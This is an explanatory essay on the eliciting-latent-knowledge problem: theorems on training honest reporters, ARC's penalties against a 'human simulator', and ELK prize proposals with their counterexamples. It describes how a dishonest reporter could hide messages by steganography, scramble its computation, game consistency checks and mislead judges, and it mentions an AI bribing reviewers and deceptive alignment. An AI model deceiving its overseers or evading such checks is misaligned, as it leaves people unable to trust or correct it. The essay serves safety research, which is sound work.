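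This supports the case that generalization is at fault. Where the engineer's labels are correct, they reward honesty, even though she knows nothing about the agent's beliefs. But Friedl and colleagues point out that Richens and Everitt take the agent's goal as given. An agent with an accurate model of the world knows both how the midpoint function behaves and what the engineer will say about it, and the model's accuracy does not determine which one it will report.

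Economists can reward honest reports even when they cannot see what people believe. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object every time for this to work. Friedl and colleagues distinguish this from eliciting latent knowledge, where developers want training to produce an agent that stays honest after the rewards stop.

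### Lemma 1

The formal argument begins with two objectives that lead to the same behavior in training. An environment is ambiguous between a training objective U and another objective V if, on every training distribution, the same policies are optimal for both:

Opt(U, σ) = Opt(V, σ) for every σ in S

V diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every policy optimal for V performs far worse under U than the best available policy. The definition sets no threshold for "far worse".

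As Friedl and colleagues use the term, an agent goal-misgeneralizes if it is optimal for the training objective on S, but on new distributions it is optimal for some other objective and does far worse by the training objective than it could. This definition excludes an agent that simply stops working in unfamiliar conditions.

Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent optimal for U on S. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the strategy may output an agent that goal-misgeneralizes by pursuing V.

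To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for V on every distribution. Since U and V have the same optimal policies on S, this agent is also optimal for U there, so the strategy may output it. But V diverges substantially from U, so on some distribution the agent does far worse by U than it could. That distribution cannot be in S, where the agent is optimal for U, so the failure appears only after training.

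In the code example, V is agreement with the engineer. The proof also works for CoinRun, where U is the coin and V is the right-hand end of the level. It does not depend on the result about causal models, so it still applies when an agent's answers affect more than its own reward.

Developers can learn more from behavior in training if they make assumptions about the agent's goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent guided by a world model may do in new environments. Friedl and colleagues note that these bounds cover only goals that stay statistically correlated with the reward when the environment changes. Agreement with the engineer may not stay correlated with correctness on snippets chosen to fool her.

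### Theorem 5.2

To apply the lemma to honesty, Friedl and colleagues compare an objective that rewards the best guess about the truth with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. In the notation of the code example:

- U_truth = 1 if D = arg max P(Y = y | o), and 0 otherwise
- U_match = 1 if D = E, and 0 otherwise

On easy snippets, the most likely truth is also the engineer's most likely verdict, so the same answers are optimal for both objectives. The two objectives have different optimal answers for the midpoint function.

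| Snippet | Agent's answer | Engineer's verdict | U_truth | U_match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy snippet with an obvious bug | "Incorrect" from either agent | Incorrect | 1 | 1 |
| Midpoint function | "Incorrect" from the honest agent | Correct | 1 | 0 |
| Midpoint function | "Correct" from the evaluation simulator | Correct | 0 | 1 |

Theorem 5.2 generalizes this example. Suppose that for every question and every σ in S,

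arg max P(E = y | o) = arg max P(Y = y | o)

but that the two sides differ for some question under a distribution outside S. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal on S, it may output the evaluation simulator and not an honest agent.

The proof applies Lemma 1 to the two objectives. The equation makes the environment ambiguous between them, and the distribution outside S makes them diverge. If every new snippet is like the midpoint function, the honest agent earns the full reward under U_truth and the simulator earns nothing.

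The theorem allows for occasional random errors in the labels, although Friedl and colleagues describe the evaluator as never making mistakes. Such errors do not change the engineer's most likely verdict on any easy snippet.

The conclusion is only that training may produce the simulator. That possibility is enough to reject a strategy under ARC's worst-case standard, but it does not establish how likely the simulator is.

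### What indifference assumes

A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. Indifference therefore depends on what the developers know as well as on the procedure. Gradient descent might produce the honest agent every time, but the strategy is still indifferent if the developers have no way of knowing that it will.

This makes part of the theorem nearly circular. The simulator is optimal on S, so if the developers cannot rule out any agent that is optimal on S, they cannot rule out the simulator. The informative part is that the simulator is still optimal on S when the labels are perfect, so a high training score can never rule it out.

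In their opening summary, Friedl and colleagues say that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior can be certain to produce an honest agent. This claim goes further than their proof, because a strategy can score behavior alone and still favor one agent through its inductive bias. If the developers could show that their procedure always favored the honest agent, the strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply. In their conclusion, Friedl and colleagues limit the claim to indifferent strategies.

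The paper's example of a strategy that is not indifferent is to keep training until the agent passes a capability threshold. This can distinguish an agent that passes from one that fails, but it doesn't help here because the honest agent and the simulator both pass.

Even with more labels, the strategy still does not favor one agent over another if both fit every label. If someone finds the overflow bug and tells the engineer, the midpoint function can become a training snippet, and agreeing with her original judgment is no longer optimal. But the theorem applies again if any other kind of snippet outside the training set would fool her. *Norms at a Price* (2026) makes a similar argument about training objectives that score behavior. Scoring a new case only adds it to the cases that training covers, and inductive bias alone determines what the model does in all other cases.

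Developers could avoid the theorem's conclusion by using information about how the agent arrives at its answers. Christiano and colleagues thought this was probably necessary, because many reporters would do well in training and some would behave badly elsewhere. In the code example, the developers might check whether the answer "correct" came from the agent's representation of the program or from its representation of the engineer. They might also penalize a feature of the computation that they expect only the simulator to have.

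Shah and colleagues likewise suggest using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to select models that give good answers for good reasons. They warn that training might then produce a model that deceives the interpretability tools as well. Selection would take the model's internal workings into account, but it could still choose the wrong model if the tools were unreliable.

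*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor that must reason about latent variables in explicit natural-language statements. Training tests whether these statements help it predict accurately. Claims about facts and reports of what people say have different syntax, so a user could ask whether the midpoint function works without asking what an engineer would say about it. The paper claims only a partial reduction of the problem, because the method covers just the knowledge that the model can put into words.

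Shah and colleagues consider another option, which is to keep many models that fit the training data and defer to people whenever the models disagree. If one model classified the midpoint function as correct and another classified it as incorrect, the engineer would at least know to look again. This would fail if every model had learned to simulate her. Shah and colleagues add that requiring the models to agree unanimously may make the system too cautious, while weighting them by their probability makes the result depend heavily on the chosen prior.

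*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to shape generalization more directly by training a language model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The method's success still depends on how the model generalizes to an evaluator better than any used in training.

### Limits of the formal model

As with Theorem 5.1, Friedl and colleagues set aside ontology mismatch. In the code example, the developers and the agent must both have a variable for whether the snippet is correct, and the question must refer to it unambiguously. This omission makes the impossibility result stronger, because it shows that the simulator can survive training even when nobody has to translate between different concepts. But the result doesn't help with the translation, which ARC considered a crucial part of the problem.

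The model also covers only questions about the value of a variable. An agent can answer whether the midpoint function is correct, but the definition doesn't cover what causes the failure, because that question is about the structure of the diagram. The agent gives its best guess without reporting its confidence, so the definition treats a guess made with 51 percent confidence the same as one made with 99 percent.

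Friedl and colleagues offer no solution to the problem. They hope others will relax these assumptions and test ways of training honest systems, including using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

### Which agent misgeneralizes?

The definition of goal misgeneralization that Friedl and colleagues use creates a difficulty for their own example. Under it, an agent misgeneralizes only if it does badly by the training objective on new distributions, but their training objective is agreement with the evaluator (U_match in the code example).

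When the engineer approves the midpoint function, the evaluation simulator scores 1 for answering "correct", and the honest agent scores 0 for answering "incorrect". The simulator is therefore optimal for the training objective on both easy and adversarial snippets, so by the definition it does not misgeneralize.

Taken literally, the definition classifies the honest agent, which is the one the developers want, as the failure. This agent is optimal for the training objective on the easy snippets. On the adversarial snippets, it competently pursues a different objective, the truth, and does very badly on the training objective.

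The proofs in the appendix confirm the problem. The proof of Theorem 5.1 uses agreement with the evaluator as the training utility. In the statement of Theorem 5.2, the training objective also corresponds to the evaluator's best guess. But the proof of Theorem 5.2 reverses the roles, with U_truth where Lemma 1 has the training objective and U_match as the objective that diverges from it.

Exchanging U_truth and U_match does not invalidate the theorem, because they have the same optimal policies on S. A strategy that is indifferent between agents that are optimal on S may output the simulator whichever objective the developers say they used. But the proof does not establish that the simulator misgeneralizes from the training objective that Friedl and colleagues wrote down. They come close to identifying this problem when they note that, with a fallible evaluator, their objective may diverge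 substantially from one that rewards honest or truthful answers.

One could defend their description by pointing out that training gives rewards only on easy snippets, never on adversarial ones, and that these rewards are the same under U_truth and U_match. A developer who meant to reward correct answers and one who meant to reward agreement with the engineer would have collected the same data. Neither would have given the reward that U_match assigns to the midpoint function, so there seems to be no reason to use that reward to decide what the training objective was.

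But we can still ask how the engineer would have labeled the midpoint function, which was outside the training set, if the developers had shown it to her. Shah and colleagues apply a similar test to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. This might be goal misgeneralization if the labelers had seen too few harmful questions. But the developers had told the labelers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, and then Shah and colleagues would not count it as goal misgeneralization. One of the people who built InstructGPT guessed that the labelers would have disagreed with one another, and Shah and colleagues did not settle the question.

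The code example is easier to decide. The engineer would have labeled the midpoint function "correct", so her feedback would have rewarded the simulator. By this test, the simulator has not misgeneralized from her feedback.

In an ordinary case of goal misgeneralization, the same feedback would correct the model if training included the new situations. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The same reward was correct for these later steps, and an agent trained with it on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200.

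If the developers also had the engineer label adversarial snippets, they would make the problem worse. She would approve the midpoint function and others like it, which would add predictable mistakes to the data and make honesty suboptimal in training, as in Theorem 5.1. More varied data would help only if its labels came from a better source.

Shah and colleagues' hypothetical about a superhuman hacker is harder to classify. Programmers compare code changes written by an AI system and click "merge" to accept good ones. The system learns to pursue the clicks, and later steals money to bribe people to approve its changes, whatever they contain. Shah and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization. That classification can rest on the judgment of unbribed programmers, who would judge as people did in training and reject a worthless change that a bribed programmer would accept. The same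 test doesn't work for the midpoint function, because nobody has influenced the engineer. She misjudges the function even though she evaluates it the same way she evaluated the training snippets.

The simulator misgeneralizes if it is judged by what the developers intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization as competent behavior in new conditions that advances a goal other than the intended one, and Langosco and colleagues also measure an agent's behavior against an intended objective. The developers wanted to know whether the code works. The honest agent answers that question, but the simulator reports what the engineer would think.

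This is a reasonable use of the word, but it weakens the diagnosis. An agent can fail at the intended objective because it generalized badly from a good training objective, or because it faithfully pursued a bad one. If "misgeneralization" covers both cases, calling the simulator an example of it does not show that the training signal was sound.

The stronger part of the case is that perfect labels on easy snippets fit the simulator and the honest agent equally well, so they cannot explain why training produced the simulator.

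## The case that the problem is choosing between equally good models

When both reporters fit perfect labels, the training procedure's inductive bias determines which one is learned. Christiano and colleagues focused their report on this problem because they thought correcting the inductive bias was more likely to be a fundamental obstacle than dealing with bad labels.

They therefore looked for a penalty that depends on how a reporter computes its answers. Training would minimize

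question-answering loss + λ × penalty

where λ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. With perfect labels, the two reporters have the same loss, so the one with the lower penalty has the lower total, however small λ is. With mistaken labels, λ has to be large enough to outweigh them. In the example with 20 photographs, the human simulator's error rate is 0.002 lower than the direct translator's, so λ times the difference between their penalties would have to exceed 0.002.

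The difficulty is finding a property that makes the human simulator score worse than the direct translator for every predictor that training might produce.

### Penalizing complexity

A human simulator needs a model of how people think, including their concepts, how those concepts relate, and how people make inferences. A direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. This suggests that the translator is the shorter program and that a penalty on complexity would favor it. Common techniques such as stopping training early or keeping a network's weights small may already have this effect. Designers could increase the translator's advantage by training a reporter to answer a single question, since the translator would then need only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole human model.

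But the simulator's length depends only on the human model, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, translation is fairly easy. Translation gets progressively longer if the predictor instead represents molecules, atoms, or the fields of fundamental physics. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that physics has only finitely many layers, but they saw no obvious limit on how complicated translation could become for other kinds of mismatch.

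In Christiano's earlier illustration, the dishonest model was short because it could point to a model of people that the predictor already contained. Here the reporter builds its own model of people instead. Christiano and colleagues preferred this version because a reporter that could not reuse the predictor's model could still learn its own.

### Gliders and cells

To make the comparison precise, they moved it to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, and a dead cell becomes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

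People who live in such a world might see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, not the individual cells. From these counts they might learn to recognize objects, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally, which players of the game call a glider, and one with 13 cells that moves in a straight line. They might call a region "active" when its counts change in a confusing way, and know that active regions settle down in 10 percent of steps and emit a glider in 2 percent.

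The predictor represents the cells themselves. It assigns probabilities to complete histories of the grid, discards the histories that do not match the counts so far, and uses the rest to forecast the next counts.

Suppose someone asks how likely a glider is to appear at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes a glider and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator converts each history into counts, works out what a person would infer from them, and reports the probability the person would give. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same counts, the simulator would still report a glider.

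Both reporters need short routines for reading the grid, which Christiano and colleagues leave out of the comparison. The translator must also contain a table of cell patterns, and the table's length is proportional to the number of cells in those patterns. The simulator must instead contain the rules by which people expect objects to behave, which grow more slowly as the patterns get larger. If an object has ten times as many cells, it takes up ten times as much space in the translator's table, but the simulator's rule "moves diagonally" stays the same length.

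Suppose, for example, that people recognize five objects, each occupying a patch of n cells. Recording which cells are alive takes one bit per cell, so the translator's table takes 5n bits. Suppose also that the human rules and the method of inference take 2,000 bits, plus log₂ n bits per object to record its size.

| Cells in each object's patch | Length of direct translator | Length of human simulator |
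|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 bits | 2,023 bits |
| 400 | 2,000 bits | 2,043 bits |
| 10,000 | 50,000 bits | 2,066 bits |

From about 409 cells upward, the simulator is the shorter program, so a penalty on complexity favors the wrong reporter. If the large patterns were regular, the result would be different, because the translator could store a rule for drawing each pattern instead of the pattern itself. Christiano and colleagues claim only that the simulator could be simpler.

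The same world is a problem for a penalty on computation time. The translator has to check every cell in a pattern to find it, so it takes longer as patterns get larger. Human inference slows down less, provided that people observe the world more coarsely as its objects get larger, as Christiano and colleagues assume.

### Penalizing computation

In other worlds, a penalty on computation time does better. The simulator has to interpret the entire video before it can answer one question, while the translator may be able to look the answer up. With a predictor of ten trillion nodes, looking it up could itself be slow. But the simulator's work grows too, because to match an operator's labels it has to search for tricks about as well as the predictor does. The translator can use the results of the predictor's search, and this advantage might last as predictors grow.

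It would last only if the training questions required a difficult search that the predictor had already completed. Designers would need questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy for a system that has worked out what happened. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a dataset of such questions, and they considered this approach much more hopeful than those they had tried earlier.

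"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing a reporter for relying on information that the predictor computes late. The predictor works out where the diamond is before it produces the video, so a reporter that relies on the finished video is suspect. The penalty would count all the computation needed to produce the internal values that the reporter reads. It would also have to count the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could read only the initial inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty.

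Suppose a thief puts up a screen that shows the diamond, takes the real one and leaves. Much later, the screen tears in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator has to wait for the end of the video, because its answer depends on whether people will see the tear.

A more careful thief reverses the order. He first alters the camera so well that nobody could ever notice, and he will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has altered the camera, it is clear what people will believe, but not whether he will steal anything. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it finds a good argument that *either* the diamond will stay *or* people will believe that it has. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training questions without causing an error, the penalty favors it. In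 the vault with the careful thief, the reporter then answers "yes" before the predictor reaches the theft.

That reporter is not a pure human simulator, because part of what it looks for is evidence that the diamond really is safe.

### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might conclude that there is a diamond in the room when the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value, a rule that would give nonsense with almost any other predictor. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Designers could therefore penalize a reporter in proportion to the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

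Anyone who knows the human model and how it maps onto the predictor already knows a good deal about the predictor. The translator's parameters can therefore help describe the predictor as well as answer questions, so a description of the predictor and translator together may be shorter than one of the predictor and a human simulator. To estimate the penalty, the training procedure would search for a simpler predictor that is still consistent with the reporter. The more it could simplify the predictor, the larger the penalty would be.

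To get around this, a human simulator could include a description of the predictor it is meant to work with. Before each answer, it would check one randomly chosen part of the actual predictor against that description, and output nonsense if they did not match. It would then work with only one predictor, as the translator does. The check takes little time, so the only substantial requirement is space to store the description.

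If the predictor takes many bits to describe, its description length may be enough to make the translator win. But the Game of Life has a few short rules and can have any number of cells. A predictor built on such rules takes few bits to describe but is still hard to translate, so the same sort of world can make the penalties on complexity, computation and fit to many predictors fail.

A predictor of a real room would also have to describe the room's initial state, including the people in it, and that description cannot be short. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work, because a human simulator describes people just as fully as a translator does, but they considered the question open. They thought the penalty was more promising in what seemed to be the typical case, where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor.

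### Penalizing inconsistency

A human simulator finds the most convincing explanation of each video separately. Someone who compared its answers across many videos might notice that the explanations do not fit together.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across all plans, there is a 1 percent chance that the vault stops him and a 1 percent chance that it tampers with the camera, so the diamond looks safe about 2 percent of the time. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the camera's memory. The predictor represents that this corrupts nearby memory, and for these plans it predicts a 49 percent chance of tampering and a 50 percent chance that the diamond looks safe. People can see the memory accesses but attach no importance to them, so they still expect a 1 percent chance of tampering and a 2 percent chance that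 the diamond looks safe.

The human simulator uses the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time, then explains those videos as a person would, attributing half of them to tampering and half to a successful defense. Overall it reports tampering in 25 percent of cases and a safe diamond in 25 percent, but hardly ever both. If the two events were independent, they would coincide about 6 percent of the time. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 percent of cases, a safe diamond in 1 percent, and both in about 0.5 percent, as expected for independent events. A penalty on this kind of negative correlation would therefore disfavor the simulator.

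The consistency check might also be very hard to evade. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a result in the theory of computation. A weak verifier can check many more claims by questioning several provers who cannot communicate, because the provers have to give compatible answers without knowing what the others were asked. Similarly, a reporter answering questions about one video has no information about which other videos its answers will be compared with.

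Even so, a reporter might learn to look consistent. It could start with the simulator's answers, search for combinations of events whose correlations would expose it, and shift its answers in the opposite direction. It could even look more consistent than the direct translator. To shift its answers correctly, it would need information about where people's expectations are wrong. Getting this by running the predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal enough of the errors. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, using this intermediate model would take almost no computation by comparison.

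Christiano and colleagues described this argument as far from watertight. They suspected that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. People choosing between consistent explanations also rely on preferences such as simplicity, which a consistency check does not supply.

### Looking at why a reporter is consistent

Several of these penalties fail against a reporter that contains the direct translator along with some dishonest shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought that such a reporter might be most of what they needed. They suggested having people, with AI assistance, try to score well on the regularized training objective themselves. Imitative generalization would supply whatever knowledge helped them do so, which might include a translation of the predictor and a list of shortcuts. If the two came separately, people could keep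 the translation and discard the shortcuts. This requires a translation that people can use, and producing one may take a lot of computation.

Christiano and colleagues were most excited by their vaguest approach, which looks at why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. A direct translator might satisfy this expectation because the predictor has one internal value for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. A human simulator satisfies it because it searches for an explanation that people would find consistent. Training could look for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer reporters whose reasons are simple or come from the structure of the predictor. The researchers could not yet define a "reason" or say exactly how training would use one.

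Christiano and colleagues had more definite advice for someone who had to deal with a powerful system at short notice. They suggested training many reporters with different combinations of penalties and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. Then only one honest reporter has to notice the problem. This would stop working if training rewarded the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. They also expected penalties that favor honest reporters to help against deceptive alignment.

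### The ELK prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 proposals received honorable mentions worth $1,000 each, which brought the total to $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample that ARC had listed so far. ARC then published new counterexamples to the main families of ideas, which covered about 90 percent of the submissions.

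Many proposals were meant to make a reporter's answers more informative, for example by rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, most of which a human simulator ignores. ARC replied that a reporter could use that state as a random seed, a number that determines the outcome of a random choice. Suppose people who see the diamond on camera think there is a 1 percent chance that someone faked the footage. The reporter could pick 1 percent of the predictor's possible states by an arbitrary rule and report a theft in those. Its answers would then change with the predictor's state and earn the reward, but would be unrelated to actual thefts.

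The most popular idea among the prizewinners is to reward a reporter when a second AI system can use its answers, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. This avoids purely random answers but risks steganography, hiding a message in something that looks innocent. A reporter could send one bit by choosing between "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is still safe". Designers can remove differences in wording and require consistent answers, but a reporter could still hide information in its answers about facts that the video does not determine, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Questions about the moon are easy to exclude, but the video may also leave open whether someone has tampered with the camera.

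Some proposals aimed to identify the human simulator by its internal computation. A reporter that models people should be easy to adapt to predict other things about them, such as how uncertain they feel, so designers could penalize any reporter that is easy to adapt. But a human simulator could carry out the same computation in scrambled form. Cryptographers consider it plausible that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its inner workings are of no use for any other purpose, and ARC thought that much simpler scrambling would defeat these proposals. If simulation takes far less computation than translation, even a scrambled simulator could take less computation than a translator.

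Abram Demski, one of the winners, proposed testing reporters with hypothetical changes. The designers choose a different answer to one question, make the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give that answer, and rerun the rest of the prediction. If the reporter now answers that the diamond is gone, its other answers should also make sense in a world without the diamond. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter monitors one part of the predictor's state. It treats any change to that part as a coded description of a hypothetical and simulates a person answering questions about that hypothetical. Changing this part is also the smallest way to produce the new answer, so the test would select that change.

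In another proposal, the predictor gets help from a second system that reasons as people do. An honest description of the room may not be the best way to get useful help, because the reporter could invent a computer in the corner whose output decides what happens next. The second system would then work out that output, and the predictor could choose the computer's program to do whatever calculation it needed.

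Other proposals fail because of how the predictor represents the world. Sam Marks, another winner, considered a series of thefts in which the thief puts up a fake screen ever faster, in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25. At the tenth attempt, say, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly identical, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answer for both, while the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes". Designers could penalize such sudden changes if they could tell when two states of the world are close. But a predictor might store its information as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would also change suddenly.

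Several winners suggested training a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. The direct translator may be the simplest reporter for a simple predictor, and each improvement to the predictor might then require only a small update to the reporter. According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine learning researchers are optimistic for a similar reason: they expect a system that is honest early in training to stay honest.

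In the Game of Life, however, a predictor that represents gliders might begin to use a second method that represents cells, at first giving it very little weight. There may be no intermediate steps between the two methods, so the translator would need a new set of patterns as soon as the second method appeared, and a human simulator for that part could be simpler. The reporter would then translate information from the old method and simulate people when the information comes from the new one. This would be hard to detect because the reporter would remain honest about much of what the predictor represents.

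A few submissions resemble the later *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They proposed training a model on data from a numbered series of increasingly careful evaluators, then asking it for the answers of an evaluator with a much higher number. ARC worried that the model would learn how the designers produced the data. Since no evaluator with so high a number had produced any of it, the model might treat the number as an accident.

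### More than one translation

The designers have to exclude other reporters besides human simulators. Here, a translator is any reporter that always maps human words onto things the predictor represents and answers according to that mapping. Even if the designers could guarantee that a reporter was a translator, a great many mappings might still make every answer in the training data true.

In the example with 20 photographs, all 20 mistaken labels are true if the reporter maps "diamond" onto "a diamond or a photograph of one". The reporter could apply this mapping consistently without any model of the labelers. Even with correct labels, it might map "diamond" onto something else that was present in exactly the same training cases.

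Gödel's completeness theorem gives a general version of this point. It implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has an interpretation that makes them all true. The theorem does not guarantee that the parts of a particular neural network can provide such an interpretation. But it does show that finding an interpretation that makes a set of answers true means little unless something else determines that it is the intended one.

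Christiano and colleagues had limited the problem in a way that partly answers this. They wanted correct answers only to questions that are unambiguous to anyone who understands what happened, and they judged an answer by the causes behind what people observe. In one of their examples, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, a reporter may tell these people that miasma was present, because they use the word for whatever normally causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, the answer should be no, even though the outbreak looks the same. By this standard, "a diamond or a photograph of one" is a mistranslation, because the photograph appears on camera for a different reason.

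They thought there was a good chance that answers to such questions would be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people alive, well and free to learn, people can leave harder questions to their future selves. If it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

The restriction makes clear which mapping is right in the cases that matter most, but not how training could find it. Christiano and colleagues said they could not specify precisely what the translation should do, or even why one should expect it to exist. A penalty that excluded every human simulator would still leave a choice among the remaining translators.

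### ARC's expectations

In December 2021, Christiano thought there was an even chance that a worst-case solution exists, and perhaps a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would change ARC's picture of the problem. His coauthors had different views. In the report, they and Christiano were optimistic that there would be significant progress by the end of 2022, toward either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard.

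That optimism came partly from the penalties. ARC's researchers had at first thought the hard part was finding any loss function that favored the direct translator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest human simulator, and they no longer knew whether they faced one fundamental difficulty or many technical ones.

The prize left this question open. Every family of ideas that ARC described in its results had a counterexample, but some of the counterexamples relied on new pessimistic assumptions about the predictor or about how little computation a dishonest reporter would need. For example, one winning proposal compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, and ARC could not say whether the best way to cheat on this proposal was computationally feasible. Anyone who wants to know which reporter training would actually produce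 therefore has a reason to test the proposal.

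## Whether the human simulator is a deceiver

Researchers looking for ways to penalize the human simulator usually call the other reporter honest, which makes the simulator sound like a liar. Whether it is lying depends on why it gives a false answer. Suppose a thief has stolen the diamond, doctored footage hides the theft, and a system answers yes when the owner asks whether the diamond is safe.

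The system may have no information about the theft. If it learned from people who are fooled by such footage, its answer is an imitated error, copied from them as a student copies a wrong date from a textbook. A system that represents the theft and still answers yes is withholding knowledge. It is also engaging in strategic deception if it answers yes because the owner's false belief serves some goal, such as keeping the owner from switching it off.

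*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward et al., 2023) defines deception for machine learning systems. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that it does not itself believe. The paper defines belief and intention by how an agent acts. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it had observed that it was false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting as it does, so that if something else had guaranteed the outcome, another action would have served it equally well.

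Strategic deception meets this definition, but imitated error does not, because a system that is only copying does not benefit from the owner's mistake. The human simulator is harder to classify. The owner believes something false, and the simulator does not share that belief in Ward and colleagues' sense, because its answer depends on the footage and would be the same whether or not the diamond was there. The remaining question is whether the simulator intentionally causes the owner's false belief.

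Training on fixed labels does not reward a reporter for misleading anyone. People watch the footage and write down "yes" before training compares the reporter's answer with theirs. The answer cannot change the label, so its effect on people makes no difference to the loss. The answer also only repeats what people would have concluded from the video anyway.

A reporter has more to gain from a false answer if people judge the answer after reading it, as in the pseudocode Christiano and colleagues give for the reporter's loss. Suppose the picture flickers and the judge suspects tampering. If the reporter falsely blames a loose cable, the judge stops suspecting tampering and approves the answer. The false explanation would have had no advantage over the truth if the judge had been certain to approve any answer, so the reporter gave it to convince the judge. This is deception by Ward and colleagues'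 definition, even if the reporter's only goal is a good score. In their experiments with language models, the goal was simply to have an evaluator rate the model as truthful.

Deceptive alignment requires a goal besides the one used in training. The four systems below give the same false answer.

| System that says the stolen diamond is safe | Does it represent the theft? | Does misleading people help it? | Does it pursue anything besides a low loss? |
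|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies fooled labelers and has no other information | No | No | No |
| Human simulator trained on fixed labels | Yes, in the predictor | No | No |
| Reporter that persuades the people who judge it | Yes, in the predictor | Yes | No |
| Deceptively aligned system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Where the knowledge is

Under ARC's rules, imitating human error counts as a failure only if the model answers badly "despite knowing better". Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs that together make a convincing case that a model knows something. One is that some feature of the model's computation varies reliably with whether the diamond is there, and that this helps the model achieve a low loss. Another is that, in the particular case, the model's outputs fit what really happened much better than they would have fit a world in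 which its answer was true.

Suppose the thief's fake screen is slightly brighter than the real room, and the predictor forecasts the change in brightness. If the diamond had still been on its pedestal, that forecast would have been wrong. The forecast is therefore evidence that the predictor represents the theft, even if no person would notice the change.

The reporter may never use what the predictor has learned. In the formal statement of the problem, the predictor and the reporter are one model with an extra output, so "the model knows better" is true of the model as a whole. But the human simulator is a part of that model that reads only the video and the actions. A person who lies normally has the truth in mind while choosing the words, whereas the simulator can produce its answer without representing the truth.

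Commenters under the Alignment Research Center's announcement disagreed about whether even the predictor would know about the tampering. One of them considered a model that treats a perfectly tampered room exactly like an untouched one. Such a model makes the same predictions as one that believes the diamond is safe, so the commenter saw no latent knowledge of the difference in it. The reply was that the knowledge lies in how the model reached that state, because it had to reason about the sensors to predict that the tampering would work. A model that mistook tampering for a successful defense would choose the wrong actions, since tampering successfully and keeping the diamond safe depend on different details.

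The first commenter partly accepted this, but would still call a simple robot confused if it had learned by trial and error to block its own sensor, because it may never have represented the difference between a good result and a faked one. ARC's argument applies to systems that predict the consequences of tampering in enough detail to represent that difference. A system that has only learned a habit that earns approval may be making an imitated error.

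Some of the proposed penalties could move the truth from the predictor into the reporter. Christiano and colleagues call the plain human simulator a "myopic" way of "playing the training game" because it considers each video separately. They expected that if inconsistency were penalized, a bad reporter would have to anticipate the checks, and its answers would often be consistent because of "its thoughts about what the training process expects" rather than any fact about the predictor.

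They also thought it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that they could improve the penalties until the typical bad reporter knew how to translate directly and combined this with other tricks. Such a reporter could work out that the diamond was gone and still say it was there. It would be more like a liar than the plain simulator is, because it would be withholding knowledge in a fuller sense.

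### What the two problems share

The complaint that ARC merged this problem with strategic deception has some basis. Christiano and colleagues believed that the techniques needed for ELK "would likely be directly applicable to deceptive alignment". They reasoned that both problems call for regularizers that favor an honest policy over another policy with the same loss. They also hoped to address both with imitative generalization, by giving people what an agent knows instead of training the agent.

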